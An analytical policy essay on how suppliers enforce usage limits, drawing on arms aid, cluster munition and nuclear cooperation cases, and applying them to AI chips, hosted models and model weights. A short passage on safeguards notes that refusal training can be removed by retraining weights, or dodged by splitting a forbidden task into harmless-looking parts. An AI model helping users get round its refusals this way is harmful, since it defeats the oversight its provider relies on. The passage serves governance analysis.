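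This could produce the same pattern in the data. In an invented example, a government has 100 of its own in a good year, receives 10 in aid and spends 20 on the donor's priority. In a bad year, it has 60, receives 30 and spends 12. Aid has tripled and cooperation has fallen by 40%, yet the government may have honored the agreement in both years. Brekhov goes further and concludes that when the two countries' interests conflict, the recipient diverts some of the aid to its own purposes under an efficient arrangement.

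The two explanations imply opposite responses to a disappointing year. Under moral hazard, the donor should pay for results instead of for the problem's existence. Under insurance, cutting aid after a bad year would remove the support that made the agreement worth keeping. Brekhov illustrates his model with Pakistan and Yemen, which supporters of the moral-hazard account also cite, so those cases cannot show which explanation is right. It would be better evidence for insurance if aid rose in years when a recipient's income collapsed but its terrorist threat stayed the same.

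Usage restrictions create less moral hazard than counterterrorism grants, because a partner does not lose its chips by successfully keeping them from prohibited users. The problem returns if the provider rewards poor security, for example by sending extra equipment and staff only to sites with repeated security failures.

### Israel's use of American cluster munitions

All of this evidence concerns requests for action or general cooperation. American arms law contains something closer to a usage restriction, because recipients agree to use the weapons only for permitted purposes such as internal security and legitimate self-defence. Grimmett (2012) points out in *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* that neither the law nor Israel's 1952 agreement with the United States defines these terms.

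Cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives over a wide area, came with tighter limits. Barak's *Doomed to be violated?* dates the agreement on them to 16 December 1976. The text remains secret, but according to accounts collected in Human Rights Watch's *Israel's Statements on the Use of Cluster Munitions*, Israel could use the American weapons only against organised Arab armies, in conditions like those of the 1967 and 1973 wars, against clearly defined military targets and away from places where civilians normally lived.

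The first test came in 1978, when Israel used the weapons in southern Lebanon. The State Department said publicly that Israel had broken the restrictions, as NZPA's *Israelis used outlawed bombs* reported. Israel apologised to the United States, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. Washington reaffirmed the limits but withheld no weapons.

In June 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon again and besieged Beirut. The Reagan administration told Congress in July that Israel "may" have violated the 1952 agreement, then suspended deliveries of cluster ammunition. A week later it made the suspension indefinite. The Christian Science Monitor's *US extends cluster-bomb ban* (1982) put the shipment at 4,000 artillery shells. At the time, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency quoted a State Department spokesman who stressed that the suspension was a policy decision, not a legal determination. Human Rights Watch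 later wrote that the United States had found a violation of the cluster agreement itself. The letters to Congress were classified and may have gone further than the public statements, but the spokesman's account and Grimmett's both describe only a possible violation.

Israel did not deny that it had used the weapons or that some had fallen in civilian areas. Its embassy told The Christian Science Monitor that the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had put heavy weapons there and become "very much a regular army", which would mean the agreement allowed the weapons' use. Franklin Lamb, an American researcher, had documented damage and casualties in 18 areas and gathered 75 affidavits from medical staff. He estimated that children, elderly people and known civilians made up about 75% or more of the injured. By October a State Department official conceded that the promised investigation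 amounted to "watching" and might never produce findings.

The suspension did Israel little harm because it already held large stocks of American cluster weapons, which the United States could not take back, and made its own, which no American agreement covered. Barak traces Israeli production to 1970, when Washington refused to supply cluster bombs during Israel's war of attrition with Egypt and Israel started a crash programme. Washington lifted the suspension in November 1988. An embassy official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Sales to Israel OKd* said Israel had given assurances that it would not use the bombs against civilians.

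Israel used cluster munitions in Lebanon again in 2006, and investigators identified some of the unexploded bomblets as American, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Under New Scrutiny*. In January 2007 the State Department again concluded that Israel "may have" broken its agreements. Israel's chief of staff said his units had disobeyed orders not to fire into populated areas, while artillery soldiers said they had received approval. Even a government that intends to comply with a restriction has to make sure its soldiers follow it.

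Israel fired cluster munitions in every large-scale conflict it fought after signing the agreement that Barak covers, in 1978, 1982 and 2006. The quiet years in between are poor evidence that the limit worked, because Israel had much less reason to fire the weapons then. Barak thinks a flexible reading of the agreement would clear Israel for 2006. He argues that the terms were written with large conventional armies in mind and had become so outdated that a strict reading made violation inevitable. On that view, the failure to update the terms when the enemy changed is partly to blame.

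By 2026 the dependence had partly reversed. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had signed a $210 million deal to buy advanced cluster shells from an Israeli state-owned company.

Other recipients' penalties were also temporary. Grimmett's illustrative cases are too few to give a rate, but they show what the United States did when it suspected misuse:

| Recipient and episode | American position on a breach | What the United States withheld | Duration |
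|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, Cyprus, 1974 | President and Congress disagreed | Arms sales, credits and deliveries | On and off from 1974, partly eased in 1975, ended in 1978 |
| Indonesia, East Timor, 1975 | No finding | New contracts and aid orders, but not equipment already on its way | Until July 1976 |
| Israel, Lebanon, 1978 and 1979 | "May" have violated | Nothing | None |
| Israel, raid on an Iraqi reactor, 1981 | "May" have violated | 16 aircraft | About ten weeks |
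| Argentina, Falkland Islands, 1982 | "May" have violated | Deliveries still due under older commitments | About five months |
| Israel, Lebanon, 1982 | "May" have violated | New cluster munitions | More than six years |

From 1976 to Grimmett's report in 2012, neither the president nor Congress formally determined that a recipient had committed a substantial violation. This may be partly because a formal finding makes a country ineligible for further sales, credits and deliveries unless the president grants a waiver, which Congress can block. A president who wants to punish a partner without losing it therefore has good reason to say only that a violation "may" have occurred and suspend a single item. If total termination is the only penalty in an AI contract, the provider could also be reluctant to confirm a breach, even with evidence of one.

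### A starting estimate for AI deals

For a limit that requires the partner to give something up, a reasonable starting estimate is a one-in-three chance each of full compliance, partial compliance and failure. The value of partial compliance depends on the clause. Halving the planned size of a surveillance programme reduces the harm it does, but a partner that guards its model weights on most days may still lose them. For clauses like the one on model weights, only full compliance counts as success, so the estimated chance of success is one in three. The chance that sharing induces compliance will be lower.

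Elias's requests mostly asked partners to carry out a policy, whereas a usage restriction asks them to refrain from something. Refraining usually takes less administrative capacity, so a weak government that could not reform its army might still manage not to build a surveillance system. That is a reason to set the estimate above one in three. But a partner has to observe a restriction for as long as it has the capability, while it can satisfy many requests with a single action. If a partner has a 90% chance of keeping a clause in any given year, and each year is independent, it has only a 59% chance of keeping it for five years. A five-year chance of one in three corresponds to roughly 80% a year. Breaches of a usage restriction are also easier to hide than an unfulfilled reform, so the recorded rate will tend to overstate compliance.

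Several features of a deal justify a higher estimate:

- The provider can easily do without the partner, unlike a patron with an army in the partner's country.
- The provider can block the forbidden use itself, or stop a benefit that the partner still needs.
- The clause defines its terms, and both sides revise it when circumstances change.

The estimate should fall if the partner has its own production or large stocks, if the provider needs the partner's territory, money or diplomatic support, or if a war could make the forbidden use valuable. A larger package alone should not raise the estimate, because Sullivan and her colleagues did not find that more aid generally brings more cooperation.

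If the interior ministry that gave up its surveillance pilot uses a service that the provider can suspend without hurting itself, about one in two would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that it complies. Suppose instead that the ministry for which surveillance is a core interest has its own machines and is in a country where the provider's government wants a military base. One in ten might be too high if the clause covers its whole surveillance programme, but the estimate should be much higher if the clause covers only the provider's machines. These adjusted figures are judgements, since no dataset measures how much each feature changes the compliance rate. Nuclear supply for peaceful use is a closer comparison in one respect, because recipients accepted limits on a technology they wanted.

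## Testing the estimate against nuclear cooperation

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology share it for peaceful purposes. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, suppliers offered reactors, fuel and training, and recipients promised not to use them for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, later checked many of these promises through site inspections and nuclear material accounting, known as safeguards. American officials expected the trade to give them influence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1957 National Security Council report, which argued that American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology would help win acceptance of safeguards.

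Nuclear cooperation deals resemble AI deals more closely than military aid does, because the supplier wanted to prevent one particular use of what it supplied, which was building a bomb. That use was hard to rule out. Any reactor running on uranium produces plutonium in its fuel, and a country that can extract the plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing) has material for a bomb. The other route is enrichment, which raises the share of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The process that makes reactor fuel also makes bomb material if it is carried far enough.

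### India's peaceful explosion

On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, Canada would pay the external costs of designing and building the reactor and train its staff, India would supply the site and labour, and the reactor would be used only for peaceful purposes. The United States agreed the same year to supply heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. The sale contract, which the State Department (1970) quoted in a cable to its embassy in New Delhi, limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

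Neither agreement defined "peaceful" or provided for inspections to check how India used the plutonium. In those years engineers in several countries hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so a peaceful bomb was not an absurd idea. According to the National Security Archive, India insisted on freedom to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives.

The warnings began early. In May 1964 American intelligence analysts noted that India was changing the fuel in the CIRUS reactor every six months, which was quick for research but ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium, as The Hindu reported when the document became public. India opened its own reprocessing plant that year. In June 1968 Canadian inspectors visiting the reactor were unsettled by data suggesting that India was heading towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary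 of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). By 1972 Canadian officials were pointing to a "blackout" in India's plutonium statistics. They disagreed about whether India needed three or four years to build a device or no more than one, according to the History and Public Policy Program's summary of a cable from that year.

In 1970 the United States also sent India a formal note stating that it would not regard an explosion using CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever the explosion was for. It reasoned that nobody could distinguish the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive from that of a weapon. India did not accept this interpretation of the promise.

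On 18 May 1974 India set off a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The test surprised the US government, partly because the Nixon administration had given the Indian programme low priority. According to the National Security Archive (2011), an official review found "no sense of urgency" about whether India was preparing a test. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable written for the American ambassador on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) warned of "a problem" with the Indian government if the plutonium had come from CIRUS. But he found no deceit in India's public statements, because Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had said a year earlier that her government was studying nuclear explosives. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) judged India more harshly, saying that it had cheated on its commitments and now admitted testing a weapon design.

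Canada ended all nuclear cooperation with India. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s but, as Miller notes, later waived them because it had other priorities. Suppliers also changed the rules for future customers. In the 1970s they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members ask for IAEA safeguards on their exports and a commitment to peaceful use. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further by requiring safeguards at all of a recipient's nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same requirement only in 1992. In *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005), Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group, argued that the 1978 act would not have existed without CIRUS and the discovery of America's secret role in supplying it.

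This requirement is known as full-scope safeguards. The equivalent in the interior ministry's deal would be a clause that covers every machine the ministry owns, not only the provider's.

### Why the promise failed

Vague wording gave India a defence, but it probably did not determine whether India tested. India had known for four years how the United States read the promise, and it tested anyway. A clear ban on explosives would have made the breach easier to declare and might have produced a faster, more united response.

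Inspection might have revealed the preparations while the suppliers still had more to withhold, but it would have had limits. In 1972 Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap or processing waste. Poor monitoring is also a weak explanation for the test itself, because India announced the explosion and so can't have been counting on secrecy.

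A nuclear weapon was not clearly a core interest for India when it signed the agreements. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in RallyPoint's *Nuclear Weapons India Nuclear Forces*, found little evidence that India was interested in a weapons programme in the 1950s. But India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. A provider that assessed India carefully in 1956 would still have missed the change, and neither agreement required anyone to reassess India later.

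By then India already had most of what it needed: the reactor, the heavy water, trained staff and its own reprocessing plant. The suppliers could not take any of these back. Canada's withdrawal deprived India of future help, but CIRUS kept running until 2010. Under the compliance condition, the gain from a breach had grown and suppliers could withhold less of the benefit. These two changes explain the failure better than the wording does. It is harder to know whether Indian leaders foresaw Canada's response and accepted it, or expected a milder one.

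### The same reactor in Taiwan

Canada also supplied Taiwan with a research reactor of the same model. In November 1972 American intelligence analysts estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, according to declassified documents collected in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007). The analysts judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a device, but they doubted it would test one. Taiwan had a strong motive because it faced China across a narrow strait and President Nixon's visit to Beijing that February had made American protection look less certain.

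Taiwan still needed a way to reprocess the reactor's fuel. Its attempts to get one, and later to enrich uranium, led to repeated confrontations with Washington:

| Year | What the United States or the IAEA found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Talks with Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant | The foreign minister said Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea |
| 1976 | A secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology | Taiwan promised in writing to stop all reprocessing activities |
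| 1977 | Suspicious work at Taiwan's nuclear research institute | Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted American demands to redirect the research |
| 1978 | Signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme | Chiang said Taiwan had no intention of developing a nuclear device |
| 1988 | A hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material, which broke earlier understandings | Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle it, shut the reactor and renounce weapons research again |

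The 1977 incident came only months after the written promise. It included attempts to use spent fuel outside the reactor site, in violation of safeguards, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016).

Taiwan's record is poor if judged strictly by the promises it kept, but it never built a bomb, and it had not yet separated any plutonium when Americans found the hot cell. In Elias's study of wartime allies, a case like this might count as partial compliance. That was enough to achieve most of what Washington wanted, because the damage would have come mainly from a finished bomb. Miller dates the end of Taiwan's weapons programme to the late 1970s, but the hot cell suggests that some of the work continued or resumed. A provider that stopped checking in 1979 would therefore have recorded a success too soon.

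Taiwan depended on the United States far more than India did. It relied on American protection, imported more than 80% of its energy, and needed enriched uranium from the United States for its planned power stations. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept the American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller also gives a key role to American threats to abandon Taiwan's defence and cut its aid, so the case cannot show what control of the fuel alone would have achieved.

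The United States also had a stronger reason to act against Taiwan's programme than against India's, which had ranked low among Washington's concerns. The United States was trying to establish normal relations with Beijing, and a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked that effort. Taiwan therefore had good reason to believe the threats.

Monitoring in Taiwan drew on several sources. American embassies heard about the attempted purchases, IAEA inspectors examined the reactor, American teams visited the research institute, and the CIA recruited agents inside it. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family while on holiday, and American officials found the hot cell soon afterwards.

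Few partners would accept this much intrusion. Chiang offered to host American scientists at Taiwan's expense, but he complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Taiwan put up with the intrusion because losing American support would have been worse. A cloud company that cannot offer military protection shouldn't expect a foreign ministry to admit inspectors on similar terms.

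Because Taiwan had no reprocessing plant, Washington could press other suppliers not to sell it one, which was another advantage Washington had lacked in India. According to Miller, American pressure in the 1970s wholly or partly stopped planned exports of sensitive technology to five countries (Taiwan, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea) or added safeguards to them. Taiwan has since accepted a ban on making nuclear fuel as part of a civilian agreement with the United States. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, the United Arab Emirates was the first to accept such a ban, in 2009.

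### Does civilian help spread weapons?

India and Taiwan make a useful contrast, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used statistical tests and concluded that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to pursue weapons and eventually acquire them. He found this even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. The title refers to an older worry that civilian technology lowers the cost of a weapons programme, so a threat too small to justify starting from nothing might be enough to tempt a government that already has reactors and engineers. His companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), uses a data set of more than 2,000 civilian agreements signed between 1950 and 2000.

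Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) contested Fuhrmann's finding in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as his paper. Kroenig's research had found a link between proliferation and sensitive assistance, which covers enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. A supplier could refuse such transfers while selling ordinary reactors.

Miller studied a narrower group, countries with power reactors in operation or under construction. He examined country-years from 1954 to 2000, in which one country observed for one year counts once, and asked how often a country began pursuing nuclear weapons in the following year. He then used other data to compare how weapons programmes fared with and without an energy programme:

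| Outcome | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Began pursuing weapons, per year | 0.51% of 780 country-years | 0.20% of 5,418 country-years |
| Acquired weapons, among countries that pursued them | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% of assessments | 51.5% of assessments |
| American intelligence overestimated it | 48.1% of assessments | 15.2% of assessments |
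| United States imposed sanctions, per year of pursuit | 29% | 8.9% |

The figures for starting a programme seem to support Fuhrmann, but they are based on about four starts in one group and eleven in the other. If only reactors already in operation count, the order reverses, and the annual rate is 0.17% for countries that had one and 0.25% for the rest. After Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, but the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, energy programmes were associated with fewer weapons programmes, but again not significantly. Miller acknowledges that such rare events give his tests limited power. His results are therefore evidence against a large effect, but they do not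 rule out a moderate one in either direction.

The two scholars also measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than twenty countries in his data signed one related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller excluded research reactors such as CIRUS, which can give a country plutonium and skills without making its electricity supply depend on foreign fuel. Both could be right if small transfers of know-how raise the risk while large energy programmes add a dependence that offsets it.

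Sweden's history fits that explanation. The country began its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for making weapons. By 1963 its officials had concluded that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense than those using natural uranium and heavy water. But choosing enriched uranium meant buying fuel from the United States and accepting American inspections. The United States kept the price low to encourage countries to make this choice, and the resulting dependence helped dissuade Sweden from building a bomb. France instead chose reactors that could produce weapons-grade plutonium without outside supplies, and used them for both electricity and weapons.

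Miller's intelligence figures also qualify the case for monitoring. Analysts were much less likely to miss progress in countries with a nuclear energy programme, but they overestimated progress there far more often, so they were hardly more accurate overall. A provider that monitors its partners closely may likewise miss fewer breaches but raise more false alarms, which also weaken a deal.

Compliance looks far better here than in military aid, but much of it wasn't caused by any deal, because most countries didn't want a bomb. Miller lists 28 countries that had energy programmes and never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009, against five that started an energy programme first and a weapons programme later. But countries with no power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of only 0.20% a year, so even a country without one had about a 94% chance of going thirty years without starting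 a weapons programme.

Countries that did pursue weapons are a harder test. Of the nine with energy programmes, five had not acquired weapons when Miller wrote, compared with five of the eight without. The five with energy programmes include Taiwan, despite its repeated breaches, and Iran, whose weapons programme may still have been under way. Civilian supply alone is therefore no reason to raise the one-in-three estimate for a limit that the partner badly wants to break. A better reason to raise it is that the partner needs the supply to continue and the provider is willing to stop it.

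### Partners that never start

A count of known breaches can also make threats look less effective than they are. In his earlier *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that since the late 1970s American sanctions had failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but had deterred other countries from starting them. Congress had made the threat credible by writing it into law. Countries that depended heavily on the United States did not start programmes, and the few that did were isolated regimes with little to lose. Washington therefore ended up imposing sanctions on the countries least likely to give in.

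The argument draws on a global sample from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of sanctions episodes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The timing also fits, since nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the author. But over the same decades more countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Cold War ended, so it is unclear from the drop alone how much the sanctions contributed.

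An AI provider's penalties will therefore probably work best if the partner knows about them before it invests in the forbidden use. A ministry that has already hired staff and built a surveillance system has more to lose by stopping than one that is still deciding whether to start. If the provider judges its threats only by what happens after it carries them out, it will overlook the ministries that the threats deterred from starting.

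### How far the comparison with AI holds

Researchers on AI governance often use nuclear agreements as a model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examined five international security arrangements, including the IAEA, and concluded that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification. It also concluded that countries might join in return for a share of safe AI applications, as the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy for its members. The IAEA's record supports the idea that benefits attract members, but India's record is a reason to doubt that members will stay compliant after receiving them.

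Nuclear suppliers had a physical advantage because inspectors can count fuel rods and power reactors need new ones. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Copied software needs no resupply, and whoever has it can make more copies without leaving anything for an inspector to count. How much an AI provider can take back therefore depends on whether it has delivered chips, a hosted service or model weights.

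Nuclear material was never as easy to control as this contrast suggests. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with modest technical skills could build centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and hide them fairly easily. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to get a bomb. Iraq then acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. A cloud provider that studies only its own usage logs could make the same mistake about a ministry that has bought servers elsewhere.

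People other than inspectors have exposed some of the most serious breaches. Wasil and colleagues write that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and defectors exposed the Soviet programme. An AI provider could prepare for such disclosures by giving a partner's employees a safe way to report misuse and by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger an inspection.

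Purpose is harder to judge in computing because face-matching software has many innocent uses, while separated plutonium is suspicious whatever its owner plans to do with it. The dispute over India's explosion suggests one remedy. The United States could not tell a peaceful explosive from a weapon, so it treated every nuclear explosive as forbidden. An AI provider could likewise ban all live face matching in public places instead of only "mass surveillance". The ministry would lose some legitimate uses and would want more in return, but the two sides would have less to argue about.

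Nuclear suppliers also had more time to update their rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards eighteen years after India's test, when much of the technology in question was still scarce and slow to build. An AI clause could be out of date within a year or two of signing, as models improve and become cheaper to run.

Like an AI deal, the nuclear bargain depended on the supplier keeping its side. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American non-proliferation policy partly to military and economic power and partly to a domestic political consensus that made American commitments believable. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lacked that consensus. Iran agreed to limits and inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, and the United States withdrew in 2018. IAEA reports showed Iran still complying at first, but Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.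 Miller (2019) recommends giving governments prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when they agree to a bargain, and suggests that export credits could help.

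## Choosing between chips, hosted services and model weights

Nuclear suppliers could withhold fuel long after they had delivered a reactor. Whether an AI provider has similar leverage depends on what it delivers. The interior ministry could buy chips, rent capacity in a data centre that the provider's own firm runs, or send questions to a hosted model. It could also receive a copy of the weights on a secured system, or download publicly available weights. Any of these could power the same surveillance programme, but the provider's chances of noticing and stopping it would differ widely.

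### What the provider keeps after delivery

IFP, an American think tank, preferred clouds run by US companies to direct sales of chips in its advice to the Commerce Department on AI exports. A cloud company can check who its customers are, keep records of basic usage and revoke access. Direct sales, IFP argued, "surrender both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders". This slightly overstates the loss, since a chip seller can still inspect buildings and refuse the next order. But the seller loses most of its control, and a provider that hands over model weights loses even more.

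| Form of access | What the provider can still see | What it can still limit | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the partner owns | Where they are, if software or an inspector reports it | Resale and further purchases, through contracts and licences | Support, updates and future shipments |
| Chips in a data centre run by the provider's own firm | Which customers use which machines, and how heavily | Who has an account and how much capacity they get | Accounts, immediately |
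| Hosted model | Requests and answers, unless privacy terms or encryption hide them | Individual requests, features and users | Access, immediately |
| Weights on the partner's secured system | Only what the system reports back | Whatever the system enforces, until someone extracts the weights | Updates, and decryption keys if the system needs them renewed |
| Openly released weights | Almost nothing | Very little beyond the terms of a licence | Future versions |

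In the compliance condition, the form of access determines how much of the benefit the provider can still take away. With the starting values, losing a hosted service cost the ministry 40 a year, and the ceiling on temptation was 54. If the ministry owned the chips, they might still be worth 90 a year to it without the provider's support. Losing that support would then cost it only 10 a year, and the ceiling would fall to 13.5. The provider regains some leverage as the chips age, because the ministry will eventually want new ones. A copy of the weights doesn't wear out, though better models may make it less valuable.

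If the provider's firm runs a data centre in the ministry's country, the firm can close the ministry's account in minutes, but the host state can send police into the building. If the weights are openly released, the provider usually has no partner to hold to a deal, because it doesn't know who has downloaded them.

### What each safeguard can establish

Customer checks establish who opened an account, who owns the company and whether either is on a restricted list, but they provide little evidence of who uses the account later. The ministry could pass every check and then lend its login to a security agency that would have failed.

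Usage logs cover what happens after that. For rented chips, they record which account used how many machines and for how long. For a hosted model, they can also include the text of each request, which is much better evidence of purpose, but even the text may not show whether the ministry is looking for a murderer or for protesters. The logs also don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the provider's machines.

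A provider can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This doesn't require anyone to read the ministry's messages, and the training remains in place if the provider hands over a copy of the weights. But someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and an ordinary user may get around refusals by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. A refusal therefore shows only that the model declined a request in that form. Customers may also object to a provider's limits, and Anthropic's dispute with the US military over such limits has reached the courts.

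Automated filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers, then block the suspicious ones or flag them for review. The provider of a hosted model can adjust its filters overnight, and the ministry can't switch them off. If the ministry ran the model on its own machines, it could leave out the filters. Stricter filters also block more legitimate work, such as a police analyst's search for a missing child.

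A provider can update a hosted service at any time, but on equipment the partner controls, an update takes effect only if the partner installs it. The partner is therefore most likely to install a new restriction when it comes with something the partner wants, such as a security fix or a faster model.

Confidential computing is a hardware technique that keeps data encrypted in a machine's memory while the processor works on it, so even the company that runs the machine cannot read it. IFP recommends it for foreign customers who worry about sovereignty and privacy. It would hide the ministry's tax records from a curious engineer, but it would also hide a list of protesters. The provider would still know whose account was active and how much computing it used.

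The same technique can protect the provider's weights in the partner's building. The hardware produces cryptographic proof of which software it is running, known as attestation, and the provider then releases the key that decrypts the model. The approved software could include a filter, which the provider would know was running without reading what passes through it. A ministry that objects to foreign inspectors might accept this compromise. But attestation cannot show whether the filter catches the right things, and it may fail against a partner with unlimited time and physical access to the machine.

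### Checking where a chip is

A server at a known location can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but not nearer. The check also needs attestation, which proves which chip is replying, because otherwise a different machine could reply in its place.

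Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in these deals, introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, software that can report where its processors are running. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, noted that customers install and manage it themselves and that Nvidia cannot use it to disable a chip. Jacobs doubted it would do much to stop smuggling, since an operator could decline to use it.

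Companies that decline now stand to lose more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region must enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software, and that it would carry out physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia did not disclose any penalties for failing to comply.

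Inspectors can also be fooled. Tom's Hardware reports that US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme used empty server shells as dummies, while the real machines travelled on after inspection.

A location check that works perfectly still shows only where a chip is, not what it computes or for whom. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use computing power abroad without importing any components. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A complete count would show that the chips had not left, but not who had rented them.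 New Commerce Department rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, address this gap.

By early December 2026, Congress was close to making chip checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, is meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in overseas data centres.

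The method of tracking chips matters as much as the requirement to track them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods under the act as drafted: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or signals that a chip sends when it comes online. An attestation here is a company's statement, which is much weaker evidence than cryptographic proof from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track chips, though they never put this in writing.

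Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the committee's March text for giving the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and for accepting "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, and the final text may differ. But the objection to announced audits is sound, because a site that knows the date can prepare, as the alleged Super Micro scheme shows.

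### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a rare wartime test of limits on a hosted service, although Starlink is not an AI system. Ukraine holds the terminals, but SpaceX runs the satellites and can change the service remotely.

SpaceX has not described its limits consistently. B1TV's *Firma SpaceX a lui Elon Musk interzice Kievului să folosească tehnologia Starlink* reports that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that Ukraine's army could use Starlink for communications but that the company had never meant to allow offensive use. She said SpaceX had taken steps to limit such use but gave no details. *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes website terms under which Starlink is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". It also quotes Musk as limiting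 the commercial service to "civilian or defensive use". A Starlink-connected drone that shoots down incoming Russian drones would violate the website's terms but not the limit Musk described.

There are also disputes about where the service worked. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson claimed that SpaceX had disabled Starlink in Russian-occupied Crimea. Musk denied it and said the area had never had coverage. If so, Ukraine lost nothing it had been using. Reuters gave a more detailed account of a separate episode around Kherson, relayed in TGRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan savaşın dengesini değiştiren emir*. Three sources said that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage, and hundreds of terminals went dead. A Ukrainian military official blamed the cut for the failure of a planned encirclement at Beryslav. Musk had earlier said that SpaceX would not do such a thing.

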